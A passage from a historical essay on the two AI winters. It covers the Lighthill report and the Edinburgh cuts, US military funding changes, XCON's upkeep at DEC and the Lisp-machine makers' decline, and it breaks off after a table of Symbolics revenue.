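# What past AI winters show about how slowdowns change expectations and research culture

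## What the AI winters were, and how a hardware shortage would differ

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and confidence in it fall sharply and stay low for years. People usually count two. The first supposedly ran from about 1974 to 1980, after the Lighthill report, a critical survey of the field for a British research council. The second began around 1987, when the market for a kind of software called expert systems collapsed. Historians accept the second but dispute whether the first happened.

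In the usual account, both AI winters began when the technology did less than its makers had promised and the people paying for it stopped. In a hardware shortage, customers would still want AI and investors would still want to fund it, but nobody could buy enough chips. Whether the winters hold lessons for a shortage depends partly on whether researchers changed course because they lost faith in the technology or because they ran short of resources.

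### The technology and its sponsors

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which a program uses hand-written rules to manipulate symbols such as words or logical statements. One showpiece was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, which answered typed English questions about a simulated table of blocks. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later became a critic. He said that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even on its simulated blocks.

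An expert system applied rules from human specialists to a narrow job. Engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rules that caused it. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed one of the best known, XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON started with 480 rules and turned customers' computer orders into configurations for the factory. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), users later came to understand that expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain.

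A neural network has no hand-written rules of this kind. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a way to train networks with several layers. By then, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, mainstream AI researchers had defined their field to exclude neural networks, and the revival took place largely outside the field's leading laboratories.

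Very little of the early money came from customers. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got going, and the US Air Force and Navy funded much of the first research. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), became the main sponsor. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it provided most of the American support from the 1960s through the 1990s. In Britain the Science Research Council (SRC) funded academic science and commissioned the Lighthill report. Private companies began investing heavily only in the 1980s; Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985.

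ARPA's early grants went mostly to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific results. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* explains that this arrangement left AI fragile because the field had few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had hardly any products that might have attracted other sponsors. Researchers therefore had to keep persuading a handful of rich backers that spectacular success was close.

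These are the main dates, mostly from the histories by the National Research Council and Senator and the columns in Communications of the ACM:

- **1956:** Researchers meet at Dartmouth for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence", a name that the organisers had introduced in their funding proposal a year earlier.
- **1962:** ARPA opens its Information Processing Techniques Office, and AI grows from a collection of small projects into a large programme.
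- **1966:** An official American committee, ALPAC, reports badly on machine translation, and US funding for it dries up.
- **1969:** Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*. Congress restricts the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use.
- **1973:** The Lighthill report appears.
- **1974–1980:** The usual dates for the first winter.
- **1982–1983:** Japan starts its ten-year Fifth Generation computer project. DARPA announces Strategic Computing, with $1 billion planned over ten years.
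- **1986:** Attendance at AI conferences peaks.
- **1987–1993:** The usual dates for the second winter, though some historians stretch it to two decades.
- **1997:** IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **About 1999:** Conference attendance reaches its lowest point.
- **2012:** Neural networks achieve a breakthrough in computer vision, and the present boom in AI grows out of it.

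### The 1984 panel and its worst case

The name "AI winter" goes back at least to 1984, in the middle of the boom. That year the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its meeting in Austin, Texas, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel by describing a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then sketched a worst case for five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", and the Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and the Japanese government immediately gets out of computing. In his scenario, every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and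 everybody hurriedly renames their projects.

McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase played on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought that neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely.

This item in the scenario came only partly true, although *How the AI Boom Went Bust* holds that by the end of the decade the disaster was unfolding just as he had described it. The Strategic Computing programme did lose direction, drifting from machine intelligence towards fast computers, but its vehicle did not stall. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that in the summer of 1987 it drove itself across country by a route it had computed from a digital map and its own sensors, and that in November it averaged 14 km/h in a formal demonstration, 4 km/h above the requirement.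 A review panel met the next day, and on its recommendations DARPA ended the vehicle's development. The agency cancelled what remained in April 1988. Elsewhere in the programme, the speech and language projects met or exceeded their goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems.

The scenario was half right about Japan. By June 1992, Japan had spent $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, missed many of its goals and offered to give the software away, according to a *New York Times* report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. But the government did not leave computing, and another programme, Real World Computing, was already getting under way.

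The start-ups did badly, though not all at once. Senator follows four of the most prominent expert-system companies, none of which exists today. Buyers took over two of them in 1998 and 1999, a third kept operating until at least 2007, and the fourth sold its assets only in 2019. Gensym, founded by an MIT graduate in 1986, built a substantial business. The makers of Lisp machines (workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI), including Texas Instruments, fared worse because general-purpose workstations overtook their machines and cost far less. Some large companies still kept their expert systems running. In 1989, the year in which McDermott had set his worst case, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems.

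According to the National Research Council, US federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, a year before the scenario's date. At least one important budget later shrank. DARPA's information sciences line, which funded its basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

The renaming came closest to what McDermott had described. Companies sold rule-based software as "business logic" in the 1990s, and Senator recalls proposals that used labels such as "decision support" instead of "AI". But some of the renaming began before any bust. A businessman in the Austin audience told the panel that his company was already trying to drop both "AI" and "expert systems" to limit its own managers' expectations. A change of name alone is therefore weak evidence of a winter.

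The panelists disagreed about how disappointment turns into a funding cut. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to come through big business. He said companies were filling AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups underperformed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and research money would disappear. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted the last step. He argued that people who find that a program makes mistakes become better informed, and that they carry on as long as a fair share of projects turn out to be helpful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted that machine makers and expert-system companies would go through a shake-out while government funding held up, which fits the figures to 1988 rather well. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

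Schank also worried that the boom itself was already doing damage. Money for products was drawing people away from science, and he feared that newcomers would come to think a doctorate meant building one more expert system.

### What can change, and two ways for a slowdown to start

The panellists did not distinguish between several things that a slowdown can affect. Expectations are what researchers, sponsors and the public believe AI will be able to do, and by when. Institutions are the laboratories, companies, grant programmes, conferences and university courses that keep people employed in the field. Research priorities are the problems and methods people choose to work on. Research culture is what members of a field treat as a good problem, a good method and proof of success, and it underlies those choices.

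Expectations, institutions and the range of research methods need not move together. In the 1980s expectations and institutions were both expanding, while the major textbooks had narrowed to symbolic methods. According to *Between the Booms*, when funding fell, university courses in AI survived, grants became harder to get, and the range of methods widened.

A capability-driven winter is a slowdown that begins when the technology fails to do what its promoters promised and funders or customers withdraw. Suppose a firm sells hospitals a program and promises that it will read scans as well as a radiologist within two years. Two years later, the program still misses common fractures. The hospitals cancel, investors lose interest, and the health ministry closes its grant scheme for similar work. Anyone who still wants to try can buy the firm's computers cheaply.

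A supply-driven pause is a slowdown that begins when an input such as chips runs short while people still want to buy and fund the technology. Suppose now that the program reads scans well and hospitals are queuing for it, but a fire closes the only factory that makes a memory chip it needs. For eighteen months the firm cannot train a better version and has to ration the current one. The price of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) rises. Investors have learned about a problem with the chip supply, but they have no new reason to doubt the program.

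A long enough hardware shortage could turn into a winter. If a firm has promised its next version by a certain date, impatient backers may not care why it is late. Trouble in the hardware business doesn't always mean there is a shortage, either. The Lisp-machine makers went under because cheaper computers were plentiful.

### Drawing lessons from two cases

There have been at most two AI winters, and one of them is disputed. Both are usually attributed to AI's limited capabilities, so there is no agreed example from before 2012 of a pause caused by a hardware shortage to compare them with.

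Each winter also had several causes at once. The Lighthill report came out in the same years that the US Congress limited what science the military could fund. In the late 1980s, brittle software, cheaper rival workstations, federal budget cuts and high wages for specialists all contributed to the second winter. Senator concludes that researchers' excitement about their own technology brought on that winter, and urges restraint about today's language models. That may be sound advice, but with so many causes, we can't tell from one episode how much the excitement contributed.

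Comparisons with another technology and another country help a little in understanding the second winter. A general downturn in computing cannot explain the expert-systems bust, because relational databases thrived. This software, which now stores most corporate records, came out of university and company laboratories at about the same time as expert systems and also reached the market through start-ups. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, which suggests that the second winter was partly a British and American event.

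Accounts of the winters also depend on who told them. Any slowdown in DARPA money hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that few histories of AI had used original records, and its own account rests largely on published sources and interviews. Even Roland and Shiman, whose book DARPA commissioned before withdrawing its support, never got full access to the agency's files.

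Different questions therefore need different kinds of evidence. Official papers and company records can show who cut what and the reasons they gave at the time. Counts of members, papers and dollars are better for finding out whether the field as a whole shrank, but they don't show why. Dated forecasts and press coverage record what people expected before they knew the outcome, but they overrepresent people who readily talked to reporters. Historians of research methods can trace which methods scientists adopted and abandoned, but they write knowing which ones succeeded.

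None of this isolates a cause. A simple model can at least show how a winter and a pause should differ. Natural experiments go further. When an event outside researchers' control affects some groups but not others, comparing the groups gives an estimate of the event's effect. These experiments come largely from other sciences, and AI may not behave the same way. The closest match to a supply-driven pause is the experience of AI developers who have run short of chips since 2022 while demand stayed strong, but this covers only a few years.

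## What official records show about the cuts of the early 1970s

The case for a first AI winter is strongest in Britain, where the Science Research Council (SRC) received a hostile survey of the field and funding soon ran out for much of the work the survey criticised. Surviving letters and committee papers support a narrower account than the usual one. The dispute was over one kind of AI research, centred on one university, and the best-documented cut came before the SRC published the survey. In the United States, Congress had tightened the rules on military research several years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

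### Two months' work for the SRC's chairman

In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) traces the affair through the private papers of Sir James Lighthill, starting with a letter of 20 September 1971 from Sir Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC. Lighthill was professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and a former head of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He was known for his work on fluid dynamics and aircraft noise, and had no background in AI.

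The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), published by the SRC, contains Lighthill's survey of AI and four replies to it. In it Lighthill explained that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, from several disciplines, and that its chairman, Flowers, wanted an independent view to set beside the specialists' advice. Lighthill undertook only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading, letters and conversations. Agar found Lighthill's bill, which came to £491.40 for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day.

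Lighthill dated his text July 1972, and it circulated privately for months before the SRC published it in early 1973. For the printed version, he removed all his comments on particular British projects. He made no costed recommendations in it and left detailed decisions to the SRC's ordinary committees. The published report therefore doesn't show which grants he thought the council should stop.

### Lighthill's case against category B

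Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, "advanced automation", covered work meant to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data. In category C, researchers built computer models of the brain and nervous system and compared them with findings from psychology and neurobiology. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By "robot" he meant any device or program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, such as a machine that stacked toy blocks or a chess program.

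He thought categories A and C were respectable but had little to do with each other. Engineers would judge an automatic inspection system by its cost and reliability, while a psychologist would want to know whether a model of memory made the same mistakes as people. Only B could join them into a single field, so if B wasn't worth funding, there was no good reason to fund "AI" as such.

Lighthill found many disappointments in categories A and C too. Machine translation had cost enormous sums, and he considered the large expenditure on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted. But he also found solid achievements in these categories, and he thought this mix of success and disappointment was typical of science. The discouragement in category B seemed to him "altogether more widespread and profound", and it made him doubt whether AI was a valid field.

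His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than the problem itself. A robot that can choose among ten actions at every step has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible three-step plans, a million six-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would get through all the ten-step plans in just under three hours, but would need almost 32 years for the fifteen-step plans. A computer a hundred times faster could check plans only two steps longer in the same time.

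Programmers got round this with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most of the options without examining them. If a rule cuts the ten choices at each step to two, only 1,024 ten-step plans remain. Lighthill objected that people had to supply the rules. The best chess programs of the day played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and he credited most of that to the people who had worked out how the program should score a position. He concluded that programs did well when programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow problem, and that a program that could solve problems in general seemed "as remote as ever".

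Lighthill mentioned limited computer power as one reason robots operated in tiny artificial worlds. But his argument implied that faster machines would soon reach the same limits, so he was describing a failure of the technology rather than a shortage of equipment.

Lighthill tested this view against SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a table, which had revived some researchers' hopes. He admired Winograd's thesis very much. But a large computer had been just enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

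The researchers' own forecasts also counted against them. Scientists whom Lighthill called able and respected had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the field's record. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with category A moving into engineering and category C into psychology and neurobiology, while category B lost prestige and then funding. Because he was advising the main British funder, his prediction about B had a good chance of being self-fulfilling.

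### The replies and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the fullest defence of category B. He said the B should stand for "basic". Researchers in this area wanted to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not the brain used them or factories could use them. Robots helped because they had to work with raw input. Trying to make machines interpret camera pictures of real objects showed researchers how messy such pictures were and how much people tidied data before giving it to a program.

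Sutherland considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument. He replied that AI researchers had known about it for years and that finding good heuristics was exactly what they were working on. Nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would take them. Lighthill had also suggested, half-jokingly, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

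He was much less kind about British laboratories. He found little first-class basic work there, judged much of the work to be about seven years behind the three main American centres, and advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away. He wanted young researchers to train in the United States and anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution to receive generous support for five to seven years.

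Roger Needham, of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland had credited category B with several useful ideas in programming, and Needham replied that many of them were older or came from elsewhere. Sixteen years earlier, he had already met one of these supposedly recent insights, that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. But he did not ask the SRC to stop funding the work. He called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities, and thought it would be disastrous either to condemn them all or to give them privileged access to money.

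The reply that probably hurt Edinburgh most came from Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a distinguished theoretical chemist who had moved to the university in 1967 to study the mind with computers. He argued that AI's main scientific value was in producing precise theories of human thought that researchers could test by running them as programs, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an archivist's account based partly on Longuet-Higgins's papers, puts him firmly on Lighthill's side, but his printed reply is a little more mixed. He had some sympathy with Sutherland's version of category B, because he thought the same general problems came up in vision, language and mathematics.

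Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test aerodynamics, which applies to both aircraft and birds. Michie said robots served the same purpose for a theory of intelligence, which was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had listed leading Americans such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy among his sources when he had only read their papers. Michie estimated that American AI was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

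Lighthill may have used Michie's own picture of the field against him. In a report for the SRC on computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks the two men's pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, published his answer separately as *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to many authors but to no specific papers. He also rejected Lighthill's three categories, writing that if one took them seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". But he thought too many AI papers merely announced that a computer had done something new, without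 explaining what anyone had learned about intelligence.

An SRC council member reading the printed volume would have found little agreement that Edinburgh deserved more money. Two of the four replies largely accepted Lighthill's conclusions, and Sutherland, the strongest defender of basic AI, thought poorly of the British work. Only Michie, whose own department had the most to lose, defended both the subject and the local laboratories.

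In June 1973 the BBC held a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. The debate publicized the dispute, but Edinburgh's robot had lost its funding four months earlier.

### How far the SRC steered Lighthill

Lighthill called his report independent, but Agar concludes that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" about the report's direction. Bushell, drawing on Agar's work, adds that the likely reason was the SRC's worry about paying for the expensive American computers that both Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the whole point of commissioning the report was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

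Michie's account gives Haigh some support, though Michie was not a neutral witness. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) says the SRC's computing committee had already reviewed the subject and chosen machine intelligence as one of three areas of long-range research that should get more support. Flowers saw a draft of that review and then asked Lighthill for another opinion on a personal basis. The SRC published the review in June 1972, and its council endorsed it. Michie says Lighthill's view prevailed even though his paper never formally went to the council.

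That Flowers told Lighthill what worried him does not show that he hired him to close a laboratory, and Haigh's column does not cite a letter in which Flowers states such an aim. Flowers also planned a small group to discuss the report and included Sutherland in it, and the SRC printed Sutherland's and Michie's attacks alongside Lighthill's text. Neither step would have been necessary if Flowers had only wanted cover for a decision he had already made.

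Lighthill did not need much steering either. Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. He had co-written a minority report in 1966 as a member of a review panel on the Culham fusion laboratory. The most likely explanation is that Flowers had doubts about the cost of AI and picked a reviewer whose answer he could guess. This fits Agar's documents. Haigh's stronger claim is possible but unproven.

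Lighthill's conversations at Edinburgh may also have mattered. In February 1972 he wrote to Alan Cook, a professor about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects Cook's briefing was particularly frank. James Fleck, whose 1982 study of the field Agar quotes, found that the talent, publicity and light teaching duties of Michie's group annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads.

Michie is not entirely reliable about Lighthill's visit. In his 1973 reply he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work at Edinburgh. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but didn't want anyone to switch it on or the project's leaders to explain it. Both versions make Lighthill look careless, but they don't fit together very well.

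### What happened at Edinburgh

The clearest example of a cut project was Freddy, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. Michie dates the end of its funding to February 1973 and the publication of Lighthill's report to April. The public row over the report therefore cannot have caused the cut, though the private text could have, because officials had had it since the summer of 1972.

Freddy also shows how much depended on the way Lighthill sorted research into categories. He named factory assembly as possibly one of the most promising areas of category A, and pointed to a new £40 million Japanese programme on it. Freddy's team was working on computer-controlled assembly, and published a paper on its system in 1975. Michie complained about the categories in 1973, pointing out that Lighthill had put a parcel-packing robot in A and a chess program in B.

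Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Michie writes that funding collapsed and trained researchers lost their jobs. He says most of them were driven abroad, and that the most gifted found it easiest to leave. Neither gives yearly totals for the SRC's AI grants or a count of the people who left, so the size of the cut is hard to judge. Michie lists nearly 80 papers, books and theses that his department produced between 1968 and 1973, which gives some idea of the research the cuts threatened.

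Some of the damage at Edinburgh came before the Lighthill report. Gregory, who had handled much of the department's routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should take on the administration. They also competed for computer time. According to Bushell, the trouble became serious enough for the university to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, and Bushell thinks his refusal to defend Michie's department probably hastened his departure.

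The University of Edinburgh treats the Lighthill report as the end of the first of four periods in its AI history. But the subject survived there. In 1974, a year after Lighthill had questioned whether AI was a field at all, the university brought most of its AI groups together in a new department named Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a separate research unit. According to the university's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, Jim Howe, who had worked on Freddy, later headed the department for many years.

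In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He blamed the department's internal difficulties for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He said his report had let the university get on with its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines", and he suggested asking the university's principal, who he said would confirm this.

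Michie thought Lighthill had broken a healthy research centre for no reason. In his view, its strength had come from mixing psychologists with computer scientists, which was what Lighthill wanted to stop. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill described his task as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

The two men were partly talking about different things. Lighthill was judging how one university ran its departments, while Michie was counting lost projects and colleagues. Bushell's evidence of quarrels before 1972 makes it plausible that a reorganisation helped, but a department can run more smoothly even after losing some of its best people. In his letter, Lighthill doesn't answer the complaint about people who left the country. In his article, Michie doesn't discuss the quarrels and asks, "Where was the sickness?"

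In October 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer gave a less partisan judgment when they reviewed British AI for the SRC's successor. They recommended strengthening Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Lighthill had listed both men among the people whose views or writings he had used, and Needham had supported him in print, so neither had an obvious motive to rescue Michie's reputation. Their advice suggests that Edinburgh was still the place to build on but was short of people and equipment nine years after the report, so both Lighthill and Michie could have found some support in it.

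Elsewhere in Britain, the report seems to have redirected research more than stopped it. Work that researchers could present as psychology remained respectable, and Longuet-Higgins, at Sussex, later developed important methods for computer vision. A later overview attached to the SRC volume describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. It dates the next major British effort to a meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey programme.

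In the article Michie was answering in 1990, Martin Lam argued that Lighthill's pessimism could not have been self-fulfilling. AI was a worldwide activity, so if category B had been promising, it would have flourished in other countries. This reasonably defends Lighthill's scientific judgment but, as Michie replied, not the effect on Britain, since successful research in America doesn't help a British team that has lost its grant.

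### Congress, ARPA and the speech programme

Many accounts of the first winter say that Lighthill's influence reached the United States. The American change they usually cite is the Mansfield amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Vietnam War had made many people uneasy about the military's influence on universities, and supporters of the amendment wanted civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund basic science instead.

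The quoted words come from section 203 of the Military Procurement Authorization Act for fiscal year 1970, which became law in November 1969. Haigh dates the legislation to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report. Congress softened the test a year after the act became law, so that research needed only a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in March 1972. All of this happened before the SRC published Lighthill's report, and Congress had passed and softened the law before Flowers commissioned the report.

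The amendment applied to physics and mathematics as much as to AI, so it is weak evidence that Congress had lost faith in intelligent machines. It did change the terms of military grants, which, according to Haigh, came to need a more direct justification and carried more conditions. Laboratories that had relied on ARPA's open-ended support lost freedom even where the money continued. The pressure increased after 1975, when George Heilmeier became the agency's director and pushed AI laboratories to show what their work would do for the armed forces.

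This change affected ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which began in 1971, ran for five years and cost about $15 million. The agency asked for a system that could understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. Misheard words that did not affect the meaning did not count as errors. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%.

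DARPA nevertheless turned down proposals for a second five-year programme. Harpy took much longer to process a sentence than a speaker took to say it, and it worked only with a strict artificial grammar that typically left a few dozen possible next words. Without that grammar, it would have faced something close to the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows a trillion four-word sentences if any word can follow any other, but only about 1.2 million if there are 33 choices at each point.

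DARPA let the speech programme that funded Carnegie Mellon end on schedule and declined to renew it. Popular accounts often say that the agency cancelled the university's grant in 1974 because the results disappointed it, but this is less accurate, since the contractors were still working towards their final demonstrations in 1976. The decision not to renew could still be called a loss of confidence, but the researchers had delivered what the agency had asked for. They had not produced a system that a military user would want.

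American researchers knew about Lighthill's report, but their letters don't show whether it influenced these later decisions. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten others from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers, and Charles Rosen of SRI wrote in June. Agar found both letters in British archives. They show that the affair worried the leading American laboratories, but they were addressed to a British funder and are not evidence of what ARPA officials thought. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory had any effect on funding abroad.

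American officials may have read the Lighthill report and found it useful in arguments they were already having, but no known memo or budget paper cites it. Without such evidence, the Mansfield amendment and ARPA's turn towards military applications are enough to explain the American changes. The documents do show American influence on Lighthill, who used the 1966 American review of machine translation as evidence when he assessed artificial intelligence for the SRC.

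## What government and company records show about the late-1980s bust

Financial records are much better for the second bust than for the first. They show that the makers of Lisp machines lost their market between 1986 and 1988, and that the best-known expert-system companies lost money at about the same time. But many customers kept using expert systems, and sales of the software probably rose in 1989. The decade's government programmes followed their own schedules, and only the American one was cut abruptly.

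### Building XCON and keeping it up to date

The computer maker DEC offered so many options on its VAX machines that almost every order was unique. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything went in the cabinets. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this job and failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes how he built a program that worked. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

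XCON had a database of components and a working memory, which held the current order and the layout completed so far. It used if-then rules to fit the parts together. One rule applied when XCON was putting circuit boards into a box, the next board was a type that connected terminals, and the box had enough free slots. The program then checked whether the connection panel also had room. On each cycle, XCON found all the rules whose conditions matched its working memory, chose one (usually the most specific) and carried it out. This changed the working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

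McDermott learned the basics from a DEC engineer and two manuals, then wrote a prototype with 250 rules in about three months of work. He ran more difficult orders through it and showed the results to DEC's own specialists. Whenever a specialist found a mistake, McDermott wrote one rule to correct it and several more for related situations that came up. By September 1979 he had about 750 rules, and the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. After a rewrite in 1980 he had about 500 rules, close to the 480 that Communications of the ACM gives for the first release.

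In a formal test in late 1979, six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC's staff expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But between May and December 1980, the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, order-entry errors, and false alarms. So XCON's data or rules were at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders.

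McDermott was surprised by a complaint that the factories couldn't use some of XCON's layouts. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add the missing parts. But the factories assembled whatever the customer had ordered and asked about the rest, so the developers had to add about 50 rules to let XCON also produce a layout without the extra parts. They added roughly 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of these filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed, and the rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets should stand in a customer's room.

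In 1981 McDermott still thought that XCON could grow easily, because he had added large new abilities without changing many of the old rules. By 1987 it still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. DEC was writing a successor in a new programming language.

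Some of this work was unavoidable, because DEC kept bringing out new products. The size of the rule base also made each change harder. If a maintainer added a rule that was more specific than an existing one, XCON would choose the new rule first, and carrying it out could change the working memory so that the old rule no longer applied. A 25-fold increase in rules, from 250 to 6,200, increases the number of pairs that could interfere in this way about 600-fold, from 31,125 to about 19 million. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so most pairs never came into play together, but a maintainer still had to know which ones did.

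Rules that programmers added one at a time also tended to overlap. In the 1980 rewrite, McDermott's group cut about 150 rules by removing duplication and finding simpler ways to do the same work. He expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

DEC could afford to maintain its internal expert systems. Its first support group had 12 people, and by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to look after all the systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings from XCON alone at $25 million a year, which is compatible with the $40 million that DEC claimed for XCON and a related system. If each of the 59 cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, so the savings would have covered the upkeep even if DEC had exaggerated them severalfold. At the same rate, a group of 12 would have cost $1.2 million a year, more than a firm hoping to save $1 million a year could have covered from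 its savings.

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could use to judge the technology. It was a misleading example. McDermott thought he had been lucky to start with the VAX, because DEC's older PDP-11 range had more than ten times as many components. If he had started with the PDP-11, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

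### The fall of the Lisp-machine makers

Researchers at MIT built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s because their programs were outgrowing shared computers. In 1980, members of MIT's AI laboratory founded two rival companies, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics, to sell the machines. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) follows both companies. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each, and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983, all built by hand. Symbolics took venture capital earlier and grew much faster. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983 and introduced its own machine the next year.

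Senator puts investment in AI in 1985 at about $1 billion, but the whole market for Lisp hardware that year was worth only $85 million. Much of the investment presumably went into in-house AI work at large companies such as General Motors and IBM. By 1986 the Lisp hardware market had grown to $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc* (1998), a student paper from MIT, give the company's revenue for the next few years, in millions of dollars:

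| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

The 1986 total fits the market share Phillips reports, since 58% of $200 million is $116 million. Product sales then fell 45% in two years, while revenue from training and other services doubled.

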